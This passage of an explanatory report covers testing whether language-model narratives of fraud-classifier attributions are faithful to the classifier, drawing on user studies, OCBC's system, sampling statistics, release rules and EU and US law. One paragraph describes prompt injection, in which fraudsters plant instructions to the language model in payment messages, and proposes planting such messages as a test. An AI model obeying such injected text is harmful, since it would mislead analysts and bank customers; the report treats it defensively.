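Each participant saw the case and the classifier's score, either alone or with a chart of the four largest attributions. The chart came with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Software generated these sentences from fixed rules, so the study did not test narratives written by a language model. The participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

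The attributions came from eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in the reference they use. Participants did not know which variant they were seeing. A statistical model separated the effect of each variant from differences between participants, datasets and cases.

The table gives each variant's effects compared with no explanation. The effects on accuracy and confidence are odds ratios, so 1.5 for accuracy would mean that the odds of a correct decision were 1.5 times as high with the explanation. The effects on time are multipliers of the median review time. Clarity ratings are instead compared with those of the average explanation, because without an explanation there is nothing to rate. The brackets contain approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

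| Reference | Accuracy | Median time | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
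| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

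No variant clearly changed accuracy, and none shortened the typical review. Two lengthened it, by 16% and 11%. But four of the eight made participants more confident, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn could encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough checking.

The intervals for accuracy are wide, so the study cannot rule out a useful or harmful effect. For example, if people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the marginal reference would allow anything from 68% to 81% with one. The rise in confidence is much better established than the lack of any effect on accuracy.

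The conditional reference, which attributed part of the score to night-time in the earlier example, had the largest estimated effect on confidence. An attribution table can therefore make readers more confident even when it attributes part of the score to a feature that has no effect on it.

The classifier's mistakes had a much clearer effect on participants' accuracy than any explanation did. The further its score was from the truth, the less likely participants were to decide correctly (odds ratio 0.19 on the study's scale of error). Professional analysts were not measurably more accurate than other participants after adjustment for other differences (odds ratio 0.94, with an interval of about 0.66 to 1.34). All these results pool the five datasets, so they are not specific to fraud.

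### Technical measures do not predict the ratings

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether technical measures of an explanation could predict how clear people found it or how confident they felt. The measures included deletion curves, stability under small changes to the case, and sparsity, which is high when a few features account for most of the attribution. After controlling for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience, they found no positive association between any measure and either rating. Participants tended to be less confident when explanations were sparser, contrary to the common assumption that people find short lists of reasons easier to understand.

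Attributions that used zeros as the reference did best on the deletion test, but participants found them the most confusing. Attributions that used cases with scores in a chosen range as the reference were the sparsest and did best when the researchers restored features in order of importance, but participants also rated them poorly for clarity.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that technical measures are useful for debugging but cannot replace studies of human behaviour. It is just as important for a bank that such studies cannot replace technical measures. If people's ratings don't follow the results of deletion tests, the bank cannot tell from a high rating whether an explanation would pass one.

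### Language models as stand-ins for analysts

None of these experiments used narratives written by a language model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) did, but it studied forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use and used language models instead of human judges. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives from SHAP values and also made the 2,730 reported judgements about the forecasts. The results are at most a hint of how fraud analysts might behave.

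The judges always saw the forecast and its inputs, and in the comparisons below they also had the SHAP values. The researchers then added or withheld the narrative. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Task | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
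| Estimate the error after studying five examples, with narratives only in the examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The narratives did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on any task. Small differences in the table mean little, because judges given narratives were right 39.2% of the time in the first experiment and 47.9% in the second, although the task and the information appear to have been the same.

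In the placebo experiment, some judges saw a narrative about a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, almost the same as judges who saw no narrative or the correct one. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that seeing text raised judges' confidence, whatever the text contained.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The rise in confidence with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment, adding the narrative to the data it described did not significantly raise confidence. The three professional analysts also reacted differently to placebos, as they were no more confident with random features than with the score alone. A well-written narrative about the wrong payment might be harder to detect than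 a list of random features, but nobody has tested this on fraud analysts.

The strongest result came from the distorted inputs. The researchers made the household's recent consumption look abnormally low in winter and abnormally high in summer, then ran the forecast again. The new narratives, which were supposed to describe the resulting attributions, presented them as if nothing were unusual. The judges accepted 70% of these forecasts as reliable without a narrative and 85% with one.

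The same could happen when a fraud classifier scores a kind of payment that was not in its training data. A narrative may accurately describe how the classifier reached a bad score and still make the score look normal. A bank's analysts could then make worse decisions with faithful narratives than with none, so poor decisions don't prove that a narrative is unfaithful.

### A high yield at OCBC

The most impressive figure from a working system comes from OCBC's search for money mules. Zhang and colleagues report that three analysts reviewed the system's alerts in its first month and confirmed 89% of them, a share the paper calls the yield, compared with 61% for the bank's existing fixed rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302.

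This is mainly due to the classifier, which selects customers for the analysts' queue before the language model writes anything. If the language model gave false reasons for every alert, the queue would still contain the same customers and the same money mules.

The narratives could affect the yield only by changing the analysts' verdicts. A narrative might lead an analyst to the right evidence whether or not it is faithful. But it might also persuade the analyst to confirm a doubtful case, which would raise the yield too, because the yield is calculated from the verdicts. OCBC feeds these verdicts back into the data for retraining, so such a mistake could also affect later scores. Zhang and colleagues do not report that this happened, and their study could not have revealed it, because they compared the whole new system with the old rules, not the new classifier's alerts with and without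 narratives.

OCBC tries to keep the narratives close to the attributions. The prompt contains the ten largest attributions, each with the feature's name, value and direction, and instructs the language model to cite only those features, name the ones that support each warning sign, and avoid speculation. Experts also review narratives periodically. These limits are sensible, but the language model may not follow its instructions, and one of the two published narratives still suggests a criminal purpose.

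Zhang and colleagues tested the narratives separately from the yield, but not for faithfulness to the classifier. In the ratings of 20 alerts mentioned earlier, the evaluators compared each narrative with the information in the prompt, which measures agreement with the attributions. The researchers did not remove the named features and score the customers again. All 20 alerts were confirmed money mules, so the ratings did not cover narratives for innocent customers.

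The completeness criterion could favour an unfaithful narrative. The evaluators judged completeness mainly by whether the text covered unusually high values, defined as those above the 90th percentile of the training data. But a value can be unusual without having much effect on the classifier's score. In the invented payment, the narrative would be expected to mention a rare night-time transfer even though the classifier gives it no weight.

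The analysts liked the narratives. They had found the SHAP charts in an earlier version of the system slow to interpret, and reported that the narratives took less effort and drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. Those signs may be worth investigating whether or not they affected the score. Zhang and colleagues give no measurements of the time or effort saved, so this is evidence only of what the analysts thought of the narratives.

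The analysts also valued being able to judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. An unfaithful narrative can do the most damage at this stage, as in the earlier example of the customer who had bought a new phone.

### Questions analysts can answer

Analysts can judge many things that tests of the classifier cannot measure. They can check a narrative's facts against the customer's record and notice when the language model has misinterpreted a feature. At OCBC, one of the most common errors was misinterpreting the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. An analyst who works with that ratio every day is more likely to notice the mistake than someone who knows only the column's name.

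Analysts can also find unclear wording. A bank could ask two analysts to read the same narrative separately and list the reasons it gives, in order of importance. If their lists differ, the text is too vague for readers to rely on, and an automatic check may misread it too. Analysts can also report whether a narrative helps them decide what to investigate next, which matters even when every statement in it is correct.

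An analyst's complaint that a reason makes no sense is also useful, but the classifier may still rely on that reason, as with the matching balances in PaySim. The complaint should go to someone who can rescore the payment.

The bank should therefore ask analysts only about what they can see. For the invented payment, they can answer "Was the device new?", "Does the receiving bank carry a high-risk code?" and "Is it clear what to check?", but not "Did the time of night raise the score?" A form that asks whether the explanation is correct mixes these questions. An analyst who ticks "correct" for the night-time narrative has confirmed that the payment was large, late and from a new device, but the bank may record the tick as approval of the reasons for the score.

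## Setting up a testing programme and deciding what may be released

An analyst's approval cannot show whether a narrative is faithful, so a bank has to base its release decisions on the technical tests. Those tests are also sometimes wrong. With real alerts, nobody knows in advance which narratives are unfaithful, so the bank should first try its tests on cases where it already knows this.

### Cases with known answers

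The simplest cases use a model whose weights the tester chose, such as the invented fraud model. The tester can use it to check the attribution software, as described earlier, and to confirm that the later tests accept the bank-code narrative and reject the night-time one. The tester can also write other formulas, including some in which two features matter only together. But tests that work on a model with five features may not work on one with 280.

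To test whether narratives are faithful, the tester can plant a shortcut in a copy of the real training data. Suppose the tester adds a column for whether a payment's reference number ends in 7, and sets it to "yes" for 95% of frauds and 5% of honest payments. A classifier trained on this copy will probably rely on the column. To confirm this, the tester switches the column to "no" on each alert, rescores it and keeps the alerts whose scores drop below the threshold. A faithful narrative for any of these alerts has to mention the reference number. A language model is very unlikely to guess this from general knowledge, so if its narrative gives the right reason, the model almost certainly took it from the attributions.

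The tester can also take narratives that have passed every test and insert one fault into each. This is harder than the earlier test with shuffled attributions, where most narratives probably contained several errors. Different faults need different tests:

| Fault inserted into the bank-code narrative | Test that should catch it | Test that will miss it |
|---|---|---|
| "At night" added as a fourth reason | Comparison with the attributions | Comprehensiveness of the whole list, which stays at 0.863 |
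| New device described as lowering the score | Comparison with the attributions | Comprehensiveness, because the named features are the same |
| Bank code left out | Ablation of the largest unnamed feature | Accuracy of the stated values and directions |
| Reasons taken from an older classifier's attributions | Ablation with the current classifier | Comparison with the older attributions |

The tester has to confirm by rescoring that an inserted reason is false before using it, because a reason such as night-time may well affect a real classifier's score.

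The tester then counts how many faults the tests catch and how many sound narratives they wrongly flag. The tester should calculate the catch rate separately for each kind of fault, because an average could hide a kind that the tests always miss. The catch rate is also only an estimate. If the tests catch 90 of 100 faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

Fraudsters may cause some faults by writing a false excuse, or an instruction to the language model, in the message attached to a payment. Gabani's survey of published systems, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), warns that genuine case records can contain text an attacker controls. It cites a public competition in which hidden instructions worked on all 13 leading models, in 0.5–8.5% of attempts. The bank can plant such messages in test payments and check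 whether the stated reasons change. If the classifier doesn't use the message, the bank can also leave it out of the prompt.

### Matching the crime instead of the model

A documented crime may seem to provide another set of known answers. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) used one to test explanations of graph neural networks. The data contained about five million simulated transfers, labelled by the laundering ring they belonged to, if any. GNNExplainer ranked the transfers around a suspicious one by their importance to the network's prediction, and the researchers compared the top-ranked transfers with the rest of the ring.

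They measured the match with the Jaccard overlap, the number of transfers in both sets divided by the number in either. For the most accurate network, GNNExplainer's overlap averaged 21.4% across 35 transfers, compared with 10.5% for a ranking by the network's attention weights and 1.0% for transfers picked at random. GNNExplainer clearly found something related to the rings.

Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap faithfulness, but it measures whether the explanation matches the crime. The network also received other details of each transfer, such as its amount and payment format. If the payment format had produced the high score, an explanation that named the whole ring would have an overlap of 100% and still be wrong about why the network gave that score. The researchers do not report removing the top-ranked transfers and scoring the case again, which would have tested whether the score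 depended on them.

Their comparison of three networks has the same problem. The average overlap between the explanations and the rings was 11.5% for the weakest detector, 14.0% for the next and 21.4% for the best. They conclude that the best detector also had the most faithful explanations. But a better detector probably relies more on the rings, so its explanations would overlap with them more even if the three detectors' explanations were equally faithful.

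The invented payment shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose investigators establish that a thief took an unusually large sum at night using a new device. The night-time narrative names exactly these three facts, so its overlap with the crime is 100%, even though the classifier gave night-time no weight. The bank-code narrative shares only the new device, one of five distinct features across its list and the investigators' list, so its overlap is 20%.

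An explanation that overlaps with a documented fraud ring is useful to an investigator looking for the ring's other transfers. The bank should report the overlap as a measure of this usefulness, separately from faithfulness.

### How many alerts to test

Once the bank knows how well its tests work, it can apply them to a random sample of real alerts. Suppose that 300 narratives produce no failures. If 1% of all narratives were false, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The result therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. For a sample of n alerts without a failure:

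highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the sample has no failures, a bank with 10,000 alerts a month could still have up to about 100 false narratives a month. A single failure in the sample would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the tests catch every false narrative. If they catch only 90%, the limit for a sample with no failures is 1.1%.

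The limit is much higher for any small group within the sample. If 30 of the 300 alerts concern customers over 75 and none of those 30 fails, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 9.5%. To lower the limit to 1% for each group, the bank needs about 300 alerts from each. The extra testing is worthwhile because an average can hide large differences between groups, such as the one between men and women in GPT-4o mini's narratives about employees.

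The bank should also sample each type of alert separately, because card payments, transfers and suspected mule accounts have different features, and a language model may describe some of them better than others. It should sample each score band separately too, because one feature may decide whether there is an alert when the score is just above the threshold, while at very high scores several features may each be enough to trigger one.

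The bank should oversample alerts with surprising attributions, since language models made most of their direction errors on features that sounded bad but had counted in the person's favour. It then has to weight the results by how common each type of alert is. Suppose that 90% of alerts are ordinary and have 1% false narratives, while the other 10% are surprising and have 20%. The overall rate is 2.9%, but an unweighted sample with equal numbers of each would show 10.5%.

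### When half the flags are wrong

Many banks will want an automatic checker to read every narrative. Suppose that 5% of narratives are false, and that the checker catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 narratives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False narratives | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct narratives | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

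Only 49% of the flags are right, because correct narratives are so common that even a low false alarm rate produces about as many flags as the real errors do. If the language model improves until only 1% of narratives are false, the share of correct flags falls to 15%. Staff may then start to ignore the checker because most of its flags are false alarms.

Flags also overstate the problem. The checker flags 9.25% of narratives, but only 5% are false. A bank that has measured its checker on planted faults can correct for this:

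share of false narratives = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05.

A second check of the flagged narratives helps if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates and independent errors, about 94% of the narratives flagged twice would be false. But the second check would also clear some false ones, so 9.5 false narratives would get through instead of 5. Two language models' errors are not independent if both models misclassify narratives because of the same vague sentence. Rescoring the payment is a better second check because it requires reading the text only to identify the named features.

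The response to a flag should depend on the consequences of a false one. Rewriting a narrative that was already correct takes only a few calls to a language model, so the bank can rewrite every flagged narrative, as long as it checks the new version. Before treating a flag as evidence that the whole system is failing, the bank should have someone confirm it.

### Rules for releasing a narrative

The bank should write its release rules before it sees any results. A reasonable minimum is that every feature named in the narrative affects the score in the direction stated, no unnamed feature has a larger attribution than a named one, and the score falls below the threshold when the tester ablates all the named features together. The bank-code narrative meets all three conditions, and the night-time narrative meets none.

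When a narrative fails, the analyst should get something else:

| Test results | What the analyst receives |
|---|---|
| The narrative meets every condition | The narrative |
| The attributions are sound but the text misreports them | A rewritten narrative that has passed the checks or, after two failed rewrites, a fixed template |
| The reasons are real but the score stays above the threshold without them | The narrative, with a sentence that states this |
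| Most of the attribution belongs to features with no plain meaning | The attributions alone, with a fixed note about those features |
| The attributions differ greatly between runs or fail the tests on the current classifier | The transaction record and the fraud score, without reasons |

Two rewrites are a sensible limit because the first produced most of the improvement in earlier tests. Prompt instructions, such as OCBC's rule that the language model must cite only the features it receives, may reduce the number of rewrites but cannot replace the check afterwards.

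The bank writes a template sentence for each feature, and a program fills in the details. For the invented payment, the result could read: "The receiving bank carries a high-risk code. Compared with a payment with no warning signs, this raised the score more than any other feature." The program cannot add a motive or a crime pattern. The explanation can still mislead if the bank uses the same sentence for different kinds of evidence, which is why Abolfadl's system cited "0 related payment(s)".

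Templates best suit text for customers or regulators, who can't compare it with the attributions. In Hong and Roth's experiments, a template helped readers predict a model's answers more than fluent prose did, even though it sounded stilted.

If the attributions are in doubt, showing them without a narrative isn't safe either. In an earlier study, attribution charts made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate, so a wrong chart could do as much harm as a wrong narrative. Withholding explanations altogether probably does less harm than a bank might fear. In the experiment with 15% fraud, analysts who had only the data and the score did about as well as those who also had explanations.

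A language model that makes the fraud decision itself needs a stricter rule, because the bank probably cannot afford to test the model's explanation for every alert. If the explanations in a tested sample often fail, the bank should withhold all of the model's explanations. If most pass, the bank can show them with a label saying that nobody has tested the explanation for this particular payment.

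The bank also needs to set a failure rate at which it stops releasing all narratives. Researchers have not established a standard figure. A bank could set a higher rate if analysts use narratives only to decide where to look first, and a lower rate if they rely on narratives when releasing payments.

### When to test again and what to record

Retraining the classifier makes all earlier results out of date. A new language model or prompt leaves the attributions valid, but the bank has to repeat every test that involves the text. If the threshold changes, the bank has to check again whether each narrative's reasons account for the alert. The bank also needs a fresh sample when new payment types appear or the customer base shifts.

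A supplier may also update a language model without telling the bank. Running the same set of known-answer cases every week can reveal such a change. The bank should add new cases regularly and hide some of them from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise tune the system to pass the cases they have seen.

For each narrative, the bank should record enough for someone else to repeat the tests:

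- the feature values at the time of scoring, the fraud score, the threshold and the classifier version
- the full attribution table, the reference, and the software's settings and random seed
- the prompt, the language model's version and every draft of the narrative
- the claims that the checker extracted, the test results and the reason for release
- the text the analyst saw and the decision that followed

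The stored feature values have to be a copy of the values the model used. A customer's seven-day average changes daily, so a tester who recalculates it a month later will be explaining a different input. These records contain sensitive data and details of how the bank detects fraud, so few people should have access to them.

### Giving away less

An explanation that helps an analyst can also help a thief. In the prediction test, the best narrative for the invented payment stated that the payment would not have triggered an alert without the bank code. A thief who read that would use a different receiving bank next time. The bank may therefore want to tell customers less than it tells analysts.

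The bank can make an explanation less specific by grouping real reasons, but it must not replace them with harmless ones. For example, "Details of the recipient raised the score" covers both the new payee and the bank code without revealing either. When the tester ablates the two together, the score falls from 0.881 to 0.269, so the statement holds. Citing the time of the payment instead would reveal even less, but it would be false.

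The bank can also test how much an explanation would help a thief. It could ask staff who don't know the classifier to change a flagged payment so that it gets through, and show only some of them the explanation meant for the customer. If those staff succeed much more often than the others, the explanation reveals too much.

Explanations can also leak customers' data. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained an attacking model to tell from a transaction's SHAP values whether the transaction had been in a classifier's training data. They used 10,000 card transactions from the IEEE-CIS data, half of them fraudulent. The attacking model was right 61.67% of the time for a single classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 51.58% when three simulated banks trained separate models and combined them, and to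 49.75% when the researchers also added random noise to the SHAP values.

Each figure comes from 1,200 explanations, so chance alone could move it by almost 3 points. The leak from the single classifier is too large to be chance, but the result for the combined model was already consistent with guessing, so the study doesn't show that the noise was needed. Gul and Homayounvala also deliberately overfitted their models, which makes this kind of attack easier, and they report only one run.

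The noise reduced the quality of the explanations. Eight of the ten most influential features stayed in the top ten, which the researchers consider enough for an auditor. That may be true of a ranking across many transactions, where random errors largely cancel out, but a narrative explains a single transaction, so its errors are not averaged out in this way.

Their method first shrinks each transaction's attributions so that the square root of the sum of their squares is at most 0.8, then adds noise to each attribution. Their description implies that the scale of the noise is the shrinking limit divided by the privacy setting, which would make its average size 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. For the invented payment, shrinking reduces the bank code's attribution from 3 to 0.63 and leaves night-time at 0. With the noise added, night-time would rank above the bank code about 29% of the time.

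For individual alerts, a bank should therefore give fewer details instead of adding noise to them.

### What the published evidence leaves out

Banks have few published results to guide these decisions. Gabani reviewed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work, 18 of them about fraud and its investigation. None of the 18 clearly reported how long each decision took or how much it cost. None reported calibration, which measures whether, for example, 80% of cases with a fraud score of 0.8 are fraud. Only three included evidence from reviewers, users or investigations.

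Gabani found the evidence on explanations especially weak. He asks whether evidence supports the stated reasons and whether tests can detect made-up reasons. He also applies his checklist to one of the most detailed systems, which investigates card fraud. Its developers evaluated 500 investigations for the relevance of the evidence and the logic of the conclusions, but did not report tests of speed, cost, calibration or resistance to attack.

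Gabani coded the survey's sources alone, and made a targeted search for moderation systems in operation but not for the cost and speed of fraud systems. Banks also have good reasons not to publish details that criminals could use. The gap in the literature therefore doesn't prove that banks lack such evidence, but outsiders cannot rely on unpublished results.

He proposes a study in which auditors read explanations that are free-form, based on attributions or based on the output of software tools, and researchers count how many false reasons the auditors detect. A bank could run this study with its own planted faults. The auditors would need the attributions or the ability to rescore the payment. Otherwise, they could catch reasons that state false facts, but not reasons that state true facts that had no effect on the score.

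### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(b) therefore does not make a fraud classifier high-risk or bring it under the Act's right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so a bank that also used the fraud score to decide on loans could not assume the exclusion still applied.

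The exclusion does not apply to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the GDPR requires when a company makes an automated decision about someone. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The referring Austrian court saw clear signs that this information contradicted the actual assessment.

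The Court held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let her give her view of the decision and contest it.

The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, though the Court prescribed no test for it. If the bank automatically refused the invented payment, sending the customer the classifier's formula would not be enough. The night-time narrative is easy to understand but describes a principle the classifier did not apply. A short, tested explanation that names the bank code, the device and the payee would be much more likely to meet both requirements.

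This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Automatically blocking someone's account may qualify, while sending an alert to an analyst who makes the actual decision may not. A company that only supplies scores is not necessarily exempt. In the Austrian case, the authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide the explanation, although it was the phone operator that had refused the contract.

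A bank may worry that an explanation will reveal trade secrets or help criminals. The GDPR's preamble, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes, states that protecting trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a news summary of the judgment, a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The GDPR also lets national or EU law restrict the right to this information where necessary and proportionate, for example to protect other people. A bank that wants to give a vaguer explanation should find out whether such a law covers its case, and it will need complete records in case an authority asks to see what it withheld from the customer.

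The United States took a different approach in April 2026, when three federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) describes a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A fraud classifier fits this description. The guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor such models, including those bought from suppliers. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

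The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so it does not require any particular explanation of a fraud score. A bank will not face supervisory criticism simply for departing from it. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which the OCC describes as new and rapidly evolving. The regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Until they extend the guidance, it covers the classifier but not the language model that writes the narrative, so a bank that validated only the models it covers could leave every narrative untested.
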